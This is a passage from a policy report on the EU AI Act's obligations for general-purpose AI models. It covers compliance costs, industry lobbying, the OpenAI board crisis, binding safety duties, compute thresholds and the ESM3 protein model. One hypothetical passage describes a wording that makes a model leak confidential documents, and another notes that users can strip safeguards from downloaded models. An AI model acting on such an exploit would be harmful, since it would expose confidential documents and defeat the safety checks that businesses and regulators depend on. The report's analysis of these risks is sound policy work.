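The Future Society acknowledges that these are rough estimates. They make compliance look like a smaller share of the investment by counting the full purchase price of the hardware, although a developer can use the same chips to train other models and serve customers. If only a tenth of the hardware cost counted toward GPT-4, the investment would fall to about €85 million and compliance's share would rise to 1.2 percent. If compliance also cost ten times as much as estimated, its share would reach 12 percent, which is no longer negligible.

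The estimate also leaves out the cost of delay. An external evaluation would take one to three months, and for a company racing its rivals to market, a month's delay could easily cost more than the evaluation. The estimate excludes the costs of liability and of fixing whatever the evaluators find. It treats common safety work, such as training a model to avoid harmful speech, as something developers would do anyway.

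Still, even in the pessimistic version, the cost becomes a serious obstacle for a model like GPT-4 only if there are two large errors in the same direction. Small models could face a much heavier burden. The Future Society made no estimate below 10^24 FLOP, but if a start-up had spent €5 million on a model and faced the same bill as in the top row of the table, compliance would have cost 16 percent of its investment. These estimates therefore support the executives' complaint about the text they were attacking in June 2023, but give little support to the November campaign against a separate tier for the largest models.

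### Cheap, quick to adapt, and useful to other people

A developer already has most of the information that a model card requires, so writing it down takes little work. Stanford CRFM thought that disclosure duties for all foundation models would improve transparency at "minimal marginal compliance cost". Disclosure rules are also easy to update, because a regulator can add a question about a new danger long before anyone knows how to reduce it.

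Once developers disclose this information, other people can use it without waiting for a regulator. A customer can choose another supplier, a researcher can look for flaws the developer missed, and a novelist who learns that a company trained a model on her books can sue. LAION's supporters argued that openness lets independent security researchers find vulnerabilities quickly. In November 2023, DOT Europe and five other technology trade associations asked for a formal mechanism for developers to tell the businesses deploying their models what those models can and cannot do.

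Transparency works best when the person who receives the information is also the person at risk. A bank choosing a model cares about its accuracy, but has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help strangers make a pathogen. The people such a pathogen would harm are not customers, so they have no contract to cancel. A researcher who finds the flaw can publish it but cannot make the developer fix it, and courts usually act after the harm is done.

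The burden of disclosure also depends on what a company has to disclose. After the deal, Mensch said that the Act should not force him to reveal business secrets, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The German AI Association had already raised the same worry about its members' proprietary information. Companies that preferred transparency to testing thus had reservations about disclosing commercially valuable information.

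Stanford CRFM did not think disclosure was enough for every model either, and proposed more demanding requirements for those with a high impact on society. The MEP Axel Voss replied to the three governments that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to include cybersecurity. Disclosure is worth the small burden it imposes, and its supporters were right to want it for nearly all models, but it is not a substitute for securing a model against theft.

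### What happened to Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Both companies accepted the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Mensch calling it "perfectly manageable" and Andrulis calling it "fine". But MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says* reports that Andrulis also warned that compliance costs would hurt. In a statement on the deal, Aleph Alpha called the requirements demanding and said their effect would depend on how the EU implemented them.

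Mistral then grew quickly. It raised €600 million in the summer of 2024 (Rojas, 2025, *Does Mistral—the French AI underdog—have what it takes*) and another €3 billion in September 2026, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes the 2026 round as the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company and says Mistral now operates in 20 countries. Samsung led the round, and *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund among the co-leaders. A private firm, EQT, manages the fund, but the Commission now supervises Mistral and also has a stake in its success.

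Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build leading models. In September 2024 Andrulis told Fortune (2024) that "just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model". He blamed the industry's consolidation and the expensive contest for computing power that followed. Two months later, in an interview quoted in heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*, he said "We can't race to spend money with OpenAI". The company turned to software for public authorities and particular industries, and Andrulis later stepped down as its leader. Its sales had also been poor. A Sifted report carried by BeBeez puts its 2023 revenue at less than €1 million, against a target of €5.5 million.

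In September 2026 Aleph Alpha signed an agreement to merge with the Canadian company Cohere. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the combined company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Berlin and Toronto. It also reports that Aleph Alpha now develops small language models. Aleph Alpha's backer, the German retailer Schwarz Group, had planned to invest €500 million. By late October the sum had grown to billions, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026).

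The AI Act is hard to blame for Aleph Alpha's retreat. The company changed course 11 months before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply and almost two years before anyone could be fined under them. Its chief executive cited money and computing power. Mistral faced the same law and prospered, so the Act alone can't explain why the two companies fared differently.

That does not show that regulation had no effect. Investors may have valued European companies less because they expected the rules, and Mistral might have grown faster without them. Neither company ever had to comply with the Parliament's original text, which they had fought hardest, so their later history is poor evidence of whether that text would have done the damage they predicted.

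### The case since 2025

The argument returned when experts began drafting the Code of Practice. In 2023 the loudest objections had come from European governments worried about American dominance, but now Meta and the US government were making a similar complaint. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". That spring, the US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, according to Kroet (2025).

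Mensch's position softened and then hardened. Bertuzzi (2025) reports that in March 2025 he called the Act premature and too focused on technology, but said it was "in a workable state" and was not Europe's biggest problem. He was more concerned about Europe's fragmented market. Yet in July Mistral joined Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and others in asking for a two-year pause, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). They wanted reasonable time to comply and further simplification of the rules.

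This complaint about timing is more specific than the old one about untested norms, and easier to defend. A company that wanted to follow the Code had at most a month between its publication and when the duties began. The year without fines made this less of a problem.

In its 2026 policy playbook, Mistral AI extended the complaint to all new rules, arguing that none should apply until its standards and guidelines exist. The company also asked the EU to define the thresholds for systemic risk, to remove overlaps between the AI Act and six other digital laws, and to excuse companies from a duty when they already meet an equivalent one elsewhere. Most of the playbook covers other topics, such as visas for researchers, doctoral funding and the shortage of venture capital. It does not repeat Mensch's 2023 argument that the law should not regulate models, and its request for clearer thresholds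 implies that some models will exceed them.

Mensch has also questioned his American competitors' motives. In 2026 he accused them of "fear marketing" and suggested that they were calling for regulation to stop others from catching up, according to PulseAugur's *Mistral AI CEO slams US rivals' 'fear marketing' on AI regulation*, which summarises a franceinfo report. The suspicion is reasonable, since established companies in many industries have welcomed rules that their smaller rivals could not afford. But American developers don't all want the same thing, as Meta's paper shows, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Their motives matter less than whether a given duty costs an entrant so much more than an incumbent that it changes who can compete. Mistral is now raising billions, partly to train more powerful models, and by The Future Society's estimates compliance accounts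 for a smaller share of costs as models get larger.

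## What is the case for binding obligations on the largest models?

Supporters of binding obligations, who rarely objected to disclosure itself, argued that disclosure alone lets the company that profits from releasing a model decide what precautions to take and whether to release it. They found an example in the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, just as the three governments were finishing their non-paper.

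### The crisis at OpenAI

OpenAI had built caution into its legal structure. *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023) describes how a non-profit board controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. The company was legally bound to uphold the non-profit's mission of building safe AI that benefits everyone, and investors' returns were capped. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, offered him a job, and more than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return. The board reinstated him, and two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him resigned.

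In an open letter to European leaders on 20 November, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has founded two AI companies, argued that governments could not rely purely on companies to regulate themselves when "even their own internal governance can be deeply conflicted" (Marcus, 2023). He asked the leaders not to "gut the EU AI Act".

The three-sentence letter doesn't explain why a boardroom dispute at OpenAI should matter to an EU law, but Marcus's reaction the day before makes the reasoning clearer. *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the investors' efforts made him feel "sick to his stomach". OpenAI was close to the best case for self-regulation, because its board had a mission to put safety first and the legal power to act on it. If that board could not enforce its decision, a voluntary code would presumably do even less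 at an ordinary company whose directors answer to shareholders.

The legal scholars Lostri and colleagues came to the same conclusion and compared AI with software security. The US government had relied on voluntary frameworks for software security for decades, and most experts came to see that approach as a failure because slowing down to write secure software was unprofitable.

The crisis is incomplete evidence, though. The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid", so nobody outside it knew exactly why it had acted, and the episode may not have been about a dangerous model at all. The crisis also doesn't settle what an outside regulator should require. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, told Reuters that the affair showed a "lack of transparency", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight*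 (2023). Lostri and colleagues declined to say what the rules should contain. The crisis therefore counts against voluntary codes, but a legal duty to disclose would address Marcus's complaint almost as well as a duty to test.

*Protect the EU AI Act*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict AI rules, points out that the social network X left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation and that the Commission could not prevent it.

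### Harm to people who are not customers

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was more concerned with what the models could do. In October 2023 he called the latest models "too powerful and too significant to let them develop without democratic oversight", according to BusinessLIVE's *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (2023).

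Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) set out their position on the AI Act in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle*, a Le Monde article of 27 November that eleven other specialists also signed. They warned of a wave of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents, and wrote that even the designers of foundation models do not understand precisely how the models work. They wanted independent experts to test the models before release and regularly afterwards, and they thought a voluntary code too uncertain to replace a testing requirement.

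Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another winner of the 2018 award, also signed an open letter to the German government. According to the Dutch IT publication Computable, they argued that only the provider knows the training data, the design of the safeguards and the model's likely weak points, so if the provider doesn't reduce a danger inside the model, nobody will. The Innovator reports that the third winner, Yann LeCun, took the other side.

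This argument is strongest when someone asks a general chatbot for help with an attack, because no customer stands between that person and the model to add a safeguard.

In 2023, Bengio accepted that the evidence for the most severe harms was thin. A year later, he compared AI development to driving on a mountain road in fog. *AI development is like speeding in a car* (Lowey, 2024) quotes him as saying that "we just don't have enough scientific evidence" to know whether there is a precipice. Bengio saw this uncertainty as a reason to slow down, while others thought it was a reason to gather information before writing rules.

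Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, belonged to the second group but later changed his mind. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take. It feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, so it supported disclosure laws in several American states. In 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown how much damage AI could do to cybersecurity, Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation".

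His account partly supports the three governments' position, since a person could take severe harm seriously in 2023 and still want to begin with disclosure. But laws take years to prepare. The EU agreed on the duties in December 2023 and could not enforce them until August 2026. If it had waited for clear evidence before starting, it would have had no duties to enforce when that evidence appeared.

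### The same policy from different views of AI

Marcus is best known for criticizing claims about large language models, which he has argued for years are unreliable and will not lead to human-level intelligence by themselves. His letter does not depend on that view, or on any view of how capable AI will become. A company whose managers have conflicts of interest can release a bad product at any level of AI capability.

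According to the abstract for Bengio's talk in *Why and how to regulate Frontier AI?*, most machine-learning researchers believe AI will reach human level across most cognitive tasks, though they disagree about when. Bengio worries that nobody knows how to make a system behave well once it is smarter than people.

Both men nevertheless asked the EU to keep enforceable rules for foundation models, as did other critics of AI hype. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, wanted regulators to concentrate on present uses "rather than being distracted by hype". He wanted that focus to include general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT because hospitals and banks would use them. The Le Monde article combines the two views by calling the models both unreliable and powerful.

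Because of this agreement, lawmakers could decide whether to regulate AI without first settling how capable it would become. But the two views lead to different priorities. People who mainly fear unreliable products will want duties for any widely used model, while those who fear a model that can design a pathogen will concentrate on the most capable ones.

### One flaw in a thousand products

A law that regulates only applications leaves businesses to deal with defects in the models they build on, which most of them cannot inspect. Bengio and colleagues called this neither fair nor desirable, and warned that European manufacturers of cars, aircraft and medical technology could end up solely responsible for the failings of somebody else's model. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis wrote that the three governments' plan would shift "all compliance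 and liability costs" to thousands of public agencies and smaller companies. The European Digital SME Alliance raised the same concern on behalf of 45,000 businesses, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Hacker argued on economic grounds that correcting an error once at the source is better than correcting it "a thousand times" in deployment. In law and economics, the "least-cost avoider" is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, and an efficient rule places the duty on that party.

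Suppose that 1,000 products use the same model, and that a certain form of words makes the model reveal confidential documents. The following figures are invented, to show how the argument works:

- The provider can find and correct the flaw for €2 million.
- After the correction, each business spends €3,000 checking that its product still works.
- If the provider does nothing, each business spends €20,000 finding the flaw, building a filter and testing it.

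Correcting the model costs €5 million in total, including the checks. Correcting the products costs €20 million. With these prices, and with all 1,000 businesses still checking their products, correcting the model is cheaper if the flaw matters in more than 250 of them. Other assumptions give other results:

| Situation | Correct the model | Correct the products |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw affects all 1,000 products | €5 million | €20 million |
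| The same, but the provider describes the flaw, saving each business €5,000 | €5 million | €15 million |
| The same, but businesses can buy and install a ready-made filter for €5,000 each | €5 million | €5 million |
| The flaw matters in only 50 products | €5 million | €1 million |

The second row tests the main reply from industry, which is that businesses need better information, as DOT Europe argued in *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023). Information helps, but in this example every business still has to build its own filter. The fourth row supports those who wanted to regulate applications. If a flaw matters only in recruitment, the few companies that sell recruitment tools can deal with it more cheaply.

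The totals also leave out how well each correction works. A business that sees only the model's answers may build a filter that misses some forms of the attack. Even if nine in ten filters work, 100 of the 1,000 products remain exposed. The provider's correction to the model reaches every product, but a mistake in it affects all 1,000.

Correcting the flaw would cost the provider €2 million and save its customers €17 million between them. Without a law, the provider has a reason to act only if the customers can threaten to leave or offer it a share of the savings. A thousand small customers choosing among a few suppliers will struggle to do either.

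Requiring companies to test their models does not determine who is liable if a model still causes harm. In a November 2023 poll for the campaign group Control AI, more than 80 percent of 1,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted the companies that create models to be legally liable for damage (Davies, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*). The EU later withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left and reports that several MEPs, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, have called for them to be closed.

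### Why a careful company may lose

Suppose two companies are about to release competing models, and another month of testing would make both models safer. If both companies wait, neither loses customers, but if only one waits, its rival has the market to itself for a month. Since neither can be sure what the other will do, both have a reason to release now, even if both would rather wait. A rule that requires both to do the extra testing removes that reason.

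The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-signatories argued against codes of conduct in an open letter to the leaders of France, Italy and Germany, AI4People's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). They wrote that self-regulation rewards companies that "gamble" by not investing in robust codes, at the expense of those that comply. Bengio also gives levelling the playing field as one of his reasons for regulation. The New York legislator Alex Bores writes in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that when competitors skip safety steps and reach the market first, "you face pressure to do the same".

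Such pressure has since affected Anthropic, a company that advertises its caution. In February 2026 it withdrew a promise to pause development if a model's capabilities outran its safety measures, and one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and suggested that third parties oversee all the leading developers.

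A company has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals for a promise it no longer wants to keep, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But the change shows how little a voluntary commitment binds a company once the company sees it as a disadvantage. Many people inside the industry want governments to step in. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among them that no company was in a position to slow down alone.

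Other critics share Mensch's suspicion that such rules protect the companies that ask for them. The subtitle of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls Amodei's fears a convenient way to crush his competition. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) raises a more serious version of the objection. It warns that strict control of the most advanced models would leave them in the hands of a few companies, which could then shape what everyone else believes and does.

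The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Testing and securing a very large model costs little compared with building it, so requiring both is unlikely to keep out a rival who can afford the training. A ban on publishing powerful models, however, would cause much of the harm described in the essay.

Brussels is also limited in what it can equalise. The AI Act binds American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, but a company can release a model elsewhere first or stay out of the EU market. Bengio has warned of a race between countries as well as companies, and EU law can do little about the race between countries.

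### Who can stop a release

If the law requires only disclosure, the company in the hospital example can publish its test results and release the model the same day. The hospital may use the results to improve its defences, but nobody can order the company to delay the release.

The Future of Life Institute also doubted that model cards would reveal much. Google researchers had introduced them in 2019 and many developers already used them, so requiring them would change little. The developer writes the card from its own assessment, and no outsider checks it.

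Amodei's 2026 proposal is meant to fill this gap. He compares advanced models to airliners, which need an authority's approval before they can carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release only because of those four dangers, with protections against political favouritism. These limits matter because a government that can block models for safety reasons might be tempted to block them for other reasons.

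*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Benifei told Soares that the Office needs political backing, money and technical expertise to use those powers. A recall would do little about a model that people have already downloaded.

Open Future opposed self-regulation but put transparency ahead of safety tests. In *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), it calls mandatory transparency and documentation "the only truly proven mechanisms" for letting researchers, regulators and civil society assess AI's effects. The organisation, which supports open-source development, also accepted further duties for models that well-funded companies use at scale.

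The power to block a release works much better alongside a duty to test. Without that duty, a regulator could in theory still stop a release on the basis of disclosed test results, but a company could protect itself by not looking for problems.

### Which models should have safety duties

In June 2023 the Parliament wanted safety duties for every foundation model, but it retreated under pressure. A discussion paper from late November, which Open Future quotes, said an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems". Yet the paper proposed testing and cybersecurity duties only for models with systemic risks, and just technical transparency for the rest.

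Hacker thought this went too far. After the deal he called for cybersecurity and red-teaming duties for all models, because smaller ones could also help attackers. He wanted every provider to have a system for preventing illegal output, and independent researchers to have a right of access so they could check companies' results. He also recommended banning the open-source release of fairly powerful models, from about 10^23 FLOP, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

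Writing in Fortune (2024), Bengio supported a Californian bill and praised it for covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train and for relying on developers' own risk assessments and basic safety tests.

The arguments suggest different boundaries. The risk of severe misuse depends on what a model can do, and training compute is a rough guide to that. The downstream argument depends on how many products use the model, and a small, cheap model may be used in more products than the largest one. Hacker's wider duties fit the downstream argument better, but they would also fall on companies much less able to pay. He cited The Future Society's estimate that compliance would cost roughly 1 percent as much as development, but that figure was for models at 10^24 FLOP, and the share could be much higher for a start-up's small model.

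MEPs have also disagreed with the Commission over which risks companies must address. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), representatives of the Act's co-legislators objected that a draft of the Code made it voluntary to assess and reduce some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They wrote that this "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

### What counts as enough, and who can tell

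A law that requires companies to reduce risk without specifying how far may leave each company free to decide for itself. This is a serious problem because even leading developers cannot fill in the details. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold or which precautions will make it safe. It adds that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

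Bengio accepts that the science is young and concludes that the law should give companies a reason to invest in finding better methods rather than prescribe particular ones. Anthropic suggests requiring developers to make a strong argument that their model is safe, which an independent party would then judge. Courts already apply open standards of this kind when they ask whether a driver or a surgeon took reasonable care.

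Regulators can still enforce an open standard against a company that ran no tests, ignored its own results or left its model unprotected. The standard is much less useful when a company did a fair amount of work and experts disagree about whether it was enough. Regulators can narrow that disagreement over time. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should spell out which measures they may demand, perhaps including cutting off a model's internet access until the provider solves a safety problem.

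The other difficulty is that the regulator may know less than the company it supervises. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

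The EU has tried to make up for this with outside help and better access to models. In June 2026 it appointed a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) examined in April would let evaluators see a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and have every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This could reveal dangers that do not show up when a tester can only send the model questions.

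Bengio told The Logic that regulators do not have the expertise to police the most advanced models, so the law should require developers to have independent auditors or insurers assess them. The developers would then pay for the expertise. An auditor who wants to keep a client may be reluctant to fail it, as financial auditors have sometimes been, whereas an insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated a danger. But insurers need to know roughly how often a loss occurs to price it, and there is no record for the rarest and most severe harms.

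## What does the law now require, and of which models?

The AI Act sets out the duties of general-purpose model providers in a few short articles. Four duties apply to nearly every provider, and several more apply to providers of systemic-risk models. Lawmakers found it harder to decide which models belong in this stricter tier, and their test starts with the amount of compute used to train the model.

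On 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began to apply, the Commission adopted guidelines explaining how it interprets these articles (DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the regulator will probably challenge a provider that departs from them.

### The duties, by type and audience

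The table below separates duties to disclose information from duties to act. It follows the text of Article 53 from the European Commission and of Article 55 from artificialintelligenceact.eu, and adds the duty to notify in Article 52.

| Duty | Type | Who receives the information | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results (Article 53) | Disclosure | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | All, except open-source models below the upper tier |
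| Explain the model's abilities and limits (Article 53) | Disclosure | Downstream providers | All, except open-source models below the upper tier |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53) | Action | None specified | All |
| Publish a summary of the training content (Article 53) | Disclosure | The public | All |
| Report that a model meets the threshold (Article 52) | Disclosure | The Commission | Systemic-risk models |
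| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it (Article 55) | Action | The AI Office, through the technical documentation | Systemic-risk models |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | Action | None specified | Systemic-risk models |
| Track and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Disclosure | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Systemic-risk models |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure (Article 55) | Action | None specified | Systemic-risk models |

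The copyright policy counts as action because a provider has to change what it collects. EU law lets rights holders declare that nobody may mine their work for data, and the provider needs a way to find and respect these declarations.

Providers must follow standardised, state-of-the-art protocols when they evaluate systemic-risk models, and must document their adversarial testing. An annex to the Act requires the technical documentation to describe how the provider evaluated the model and what it found, so the regulator can obtain more information about these models than about ordinary ones.

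The duty to assess and mitigate covers only systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The provider must consider risks from the model's development, release and use.

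The definition of a serious incident, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, covers death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If an attacker used a model to enter a hospital's network and left without touching anything, the event would probably not qualify. The theft of patient records might, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The definition also refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 applies to models, so a provider has to judge when a failure in someone else's product counts as an incident involving its own model.

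Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists and keeps a copy for the authorities. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office.

If the model in the hospital example is in the upper tier, the company had to test it for such dangers and now has to reduce the danger, secure the model and show its test results to the AI Office on request. It doesn't need permission to release the model. The hospital has no right to see the results, and even if it built its own software on the model, it could expect only a description of the model's abilities and limits. If the model is below the upper tier, these articles don't require the company to reduce the danger.

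Article 55 also doesn't specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can use the Code of Practice to show that they have done enough. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. A provider that uses neither has to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

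### What open-source developers can leave out

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify. A developer that meets these conditions is exempt from the first two duties in the table and does not need a representative, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

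The usual justification, that anyone can examine an open model, is only partly convincing. Researchers can use published weights to find out what a model does, but they can learn little from the weights about how the developer trained and tested it, which the technical documentation is meant to explain.

The exemption ends at the upper tier, where open-source developers have the same duties as closed ones. The duty to protect the model from theft suits them poorly. They can secure their servers during training, but once they publish the weights, anyone can download them.

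### How a model enters the upper tier

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. There is no agreed test for whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, so the Act presumes that they do if the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

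A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains the second condition on the grounds that training a large model takes a lot of planning and computing power has to be set aside in advance, so the developer will usually know well before training ends that the model will pass the threshold.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can dispute its model's classification by sending arguments with its notification. It must show that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. Spain's note of October 2023 had proposed a similar right of reply.

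The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It has to consider the criteria in an annex. The first three in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* are again about size: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. The European Commission mentions others that are closer to what people worry about, including tests of the model's capabilities, its number of users and the tools it can use. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, a figure that also appeared in Spain's drafts. The Commission still has to decide whether to designate such a model. A provider can ask for a new assessment six months after a designation.

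These rules still apply to a company that offers its model only through its own chatbot. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that building a model into a product on the market generally counts as placing the model itself on the market. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but it does not apply to systemic-risk models.

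### Calculating the compute

For a typical language model, this formula gives a good estimate of the main training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, for a total of about six.

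| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Upper tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No, at 63 percent of the threshold |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes, at nearly four times the threshold |

The larger model would also have been in the lower tier if negotiators had adopted the Council's proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP in December 2023.

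The smaller model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. It could also cross without a longer main training run, because the Act counts cumulative compute, which according to one of its recitals includes generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning the model after the main run. The developer therefore has about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP left for these activities before its duties change.

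The European Commission says companies that adapt someone else's model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. Under the guidelines, this normally means the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model took. For the larger model in the table, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses and is itself above the threshold for a new systemic-risk model.

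### Is compute a good measure of danger?

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before the model exists. Tests of a model's abilities come later, and experts disagree about what the results mean.

Compute measures the resources used to train a model, which are only loosely related to the harm the model could do. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a compute threshold may miss smaller systems that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and catch very large models that few institutions depend on. They compare AI with finance, where research on systemic risk looks mainly at how failures spread between institutions. On this view, a modest model that screened applicants for half of Europe's employers could do more widespread damage than the largest model would if it had few users.

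In 2023 Philipp Hacker asked for a threshold of 10^24, but no compute threshold would solve this problem, because compute does not indicate who relies on a model. The Act addresses the recruitment example separately by treating hiring software as high-risk, whatever model it runs on. The criticism is stronger for uses not on the high-risk list.

#### A biology model outside the rules

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose possible dangers have little to do with its size. ESM3 designs proteins. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download for research, while the two larger ones are available only through the developer's service, which filters requests for safety.

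The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the pathogen and turning it into a weapon. The researchers based this conclusion on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, without running experiments. They also cite other scientists who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. So the paper is better evidence of a gap in the law than of a danger from ESM3.

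The rules do leave a gap, though. ESM3 is below 10^25 FLOP, so it would count as a model with systemic risk only if the Commission designated it. Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs to consider. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and under its guidelines such a model would normally generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also list models for playing chess and for simulating weather or physical systems as examples of models the rules do not cover.

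The paper appears to overstate the training compute of the smallest version, the one anyone can download. It reports 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the guidelines' threshold for a general-purpose model. But with the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens that the paper reports, the formula above gives about 6.5 × 10^21, roughly a fifteenth of that threshold. The published figure is much closer to the formula's result for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version therefore probably fails both parts of the guidelines' test, so removing the language requirement, as the paper suggests, would not by itself make it a general-purpose model under the guidelines.

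The paper's other proposals could still work. The guidelines' test is only indicative, and they state that each model needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission could therefore interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 anyway, though the provider might well challenge that in court. The EU could also amend Article 51 so that a specialised model can enter the upper tier without being general-purpose. That would be the most direct solution but would require new legislation. A third option is to regulate biological models through export controls or the EU's planned biotechnology law, which would avoid stretching "general-purpose" to cover a tool that only works with proteins.

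#### Doing more with less compute

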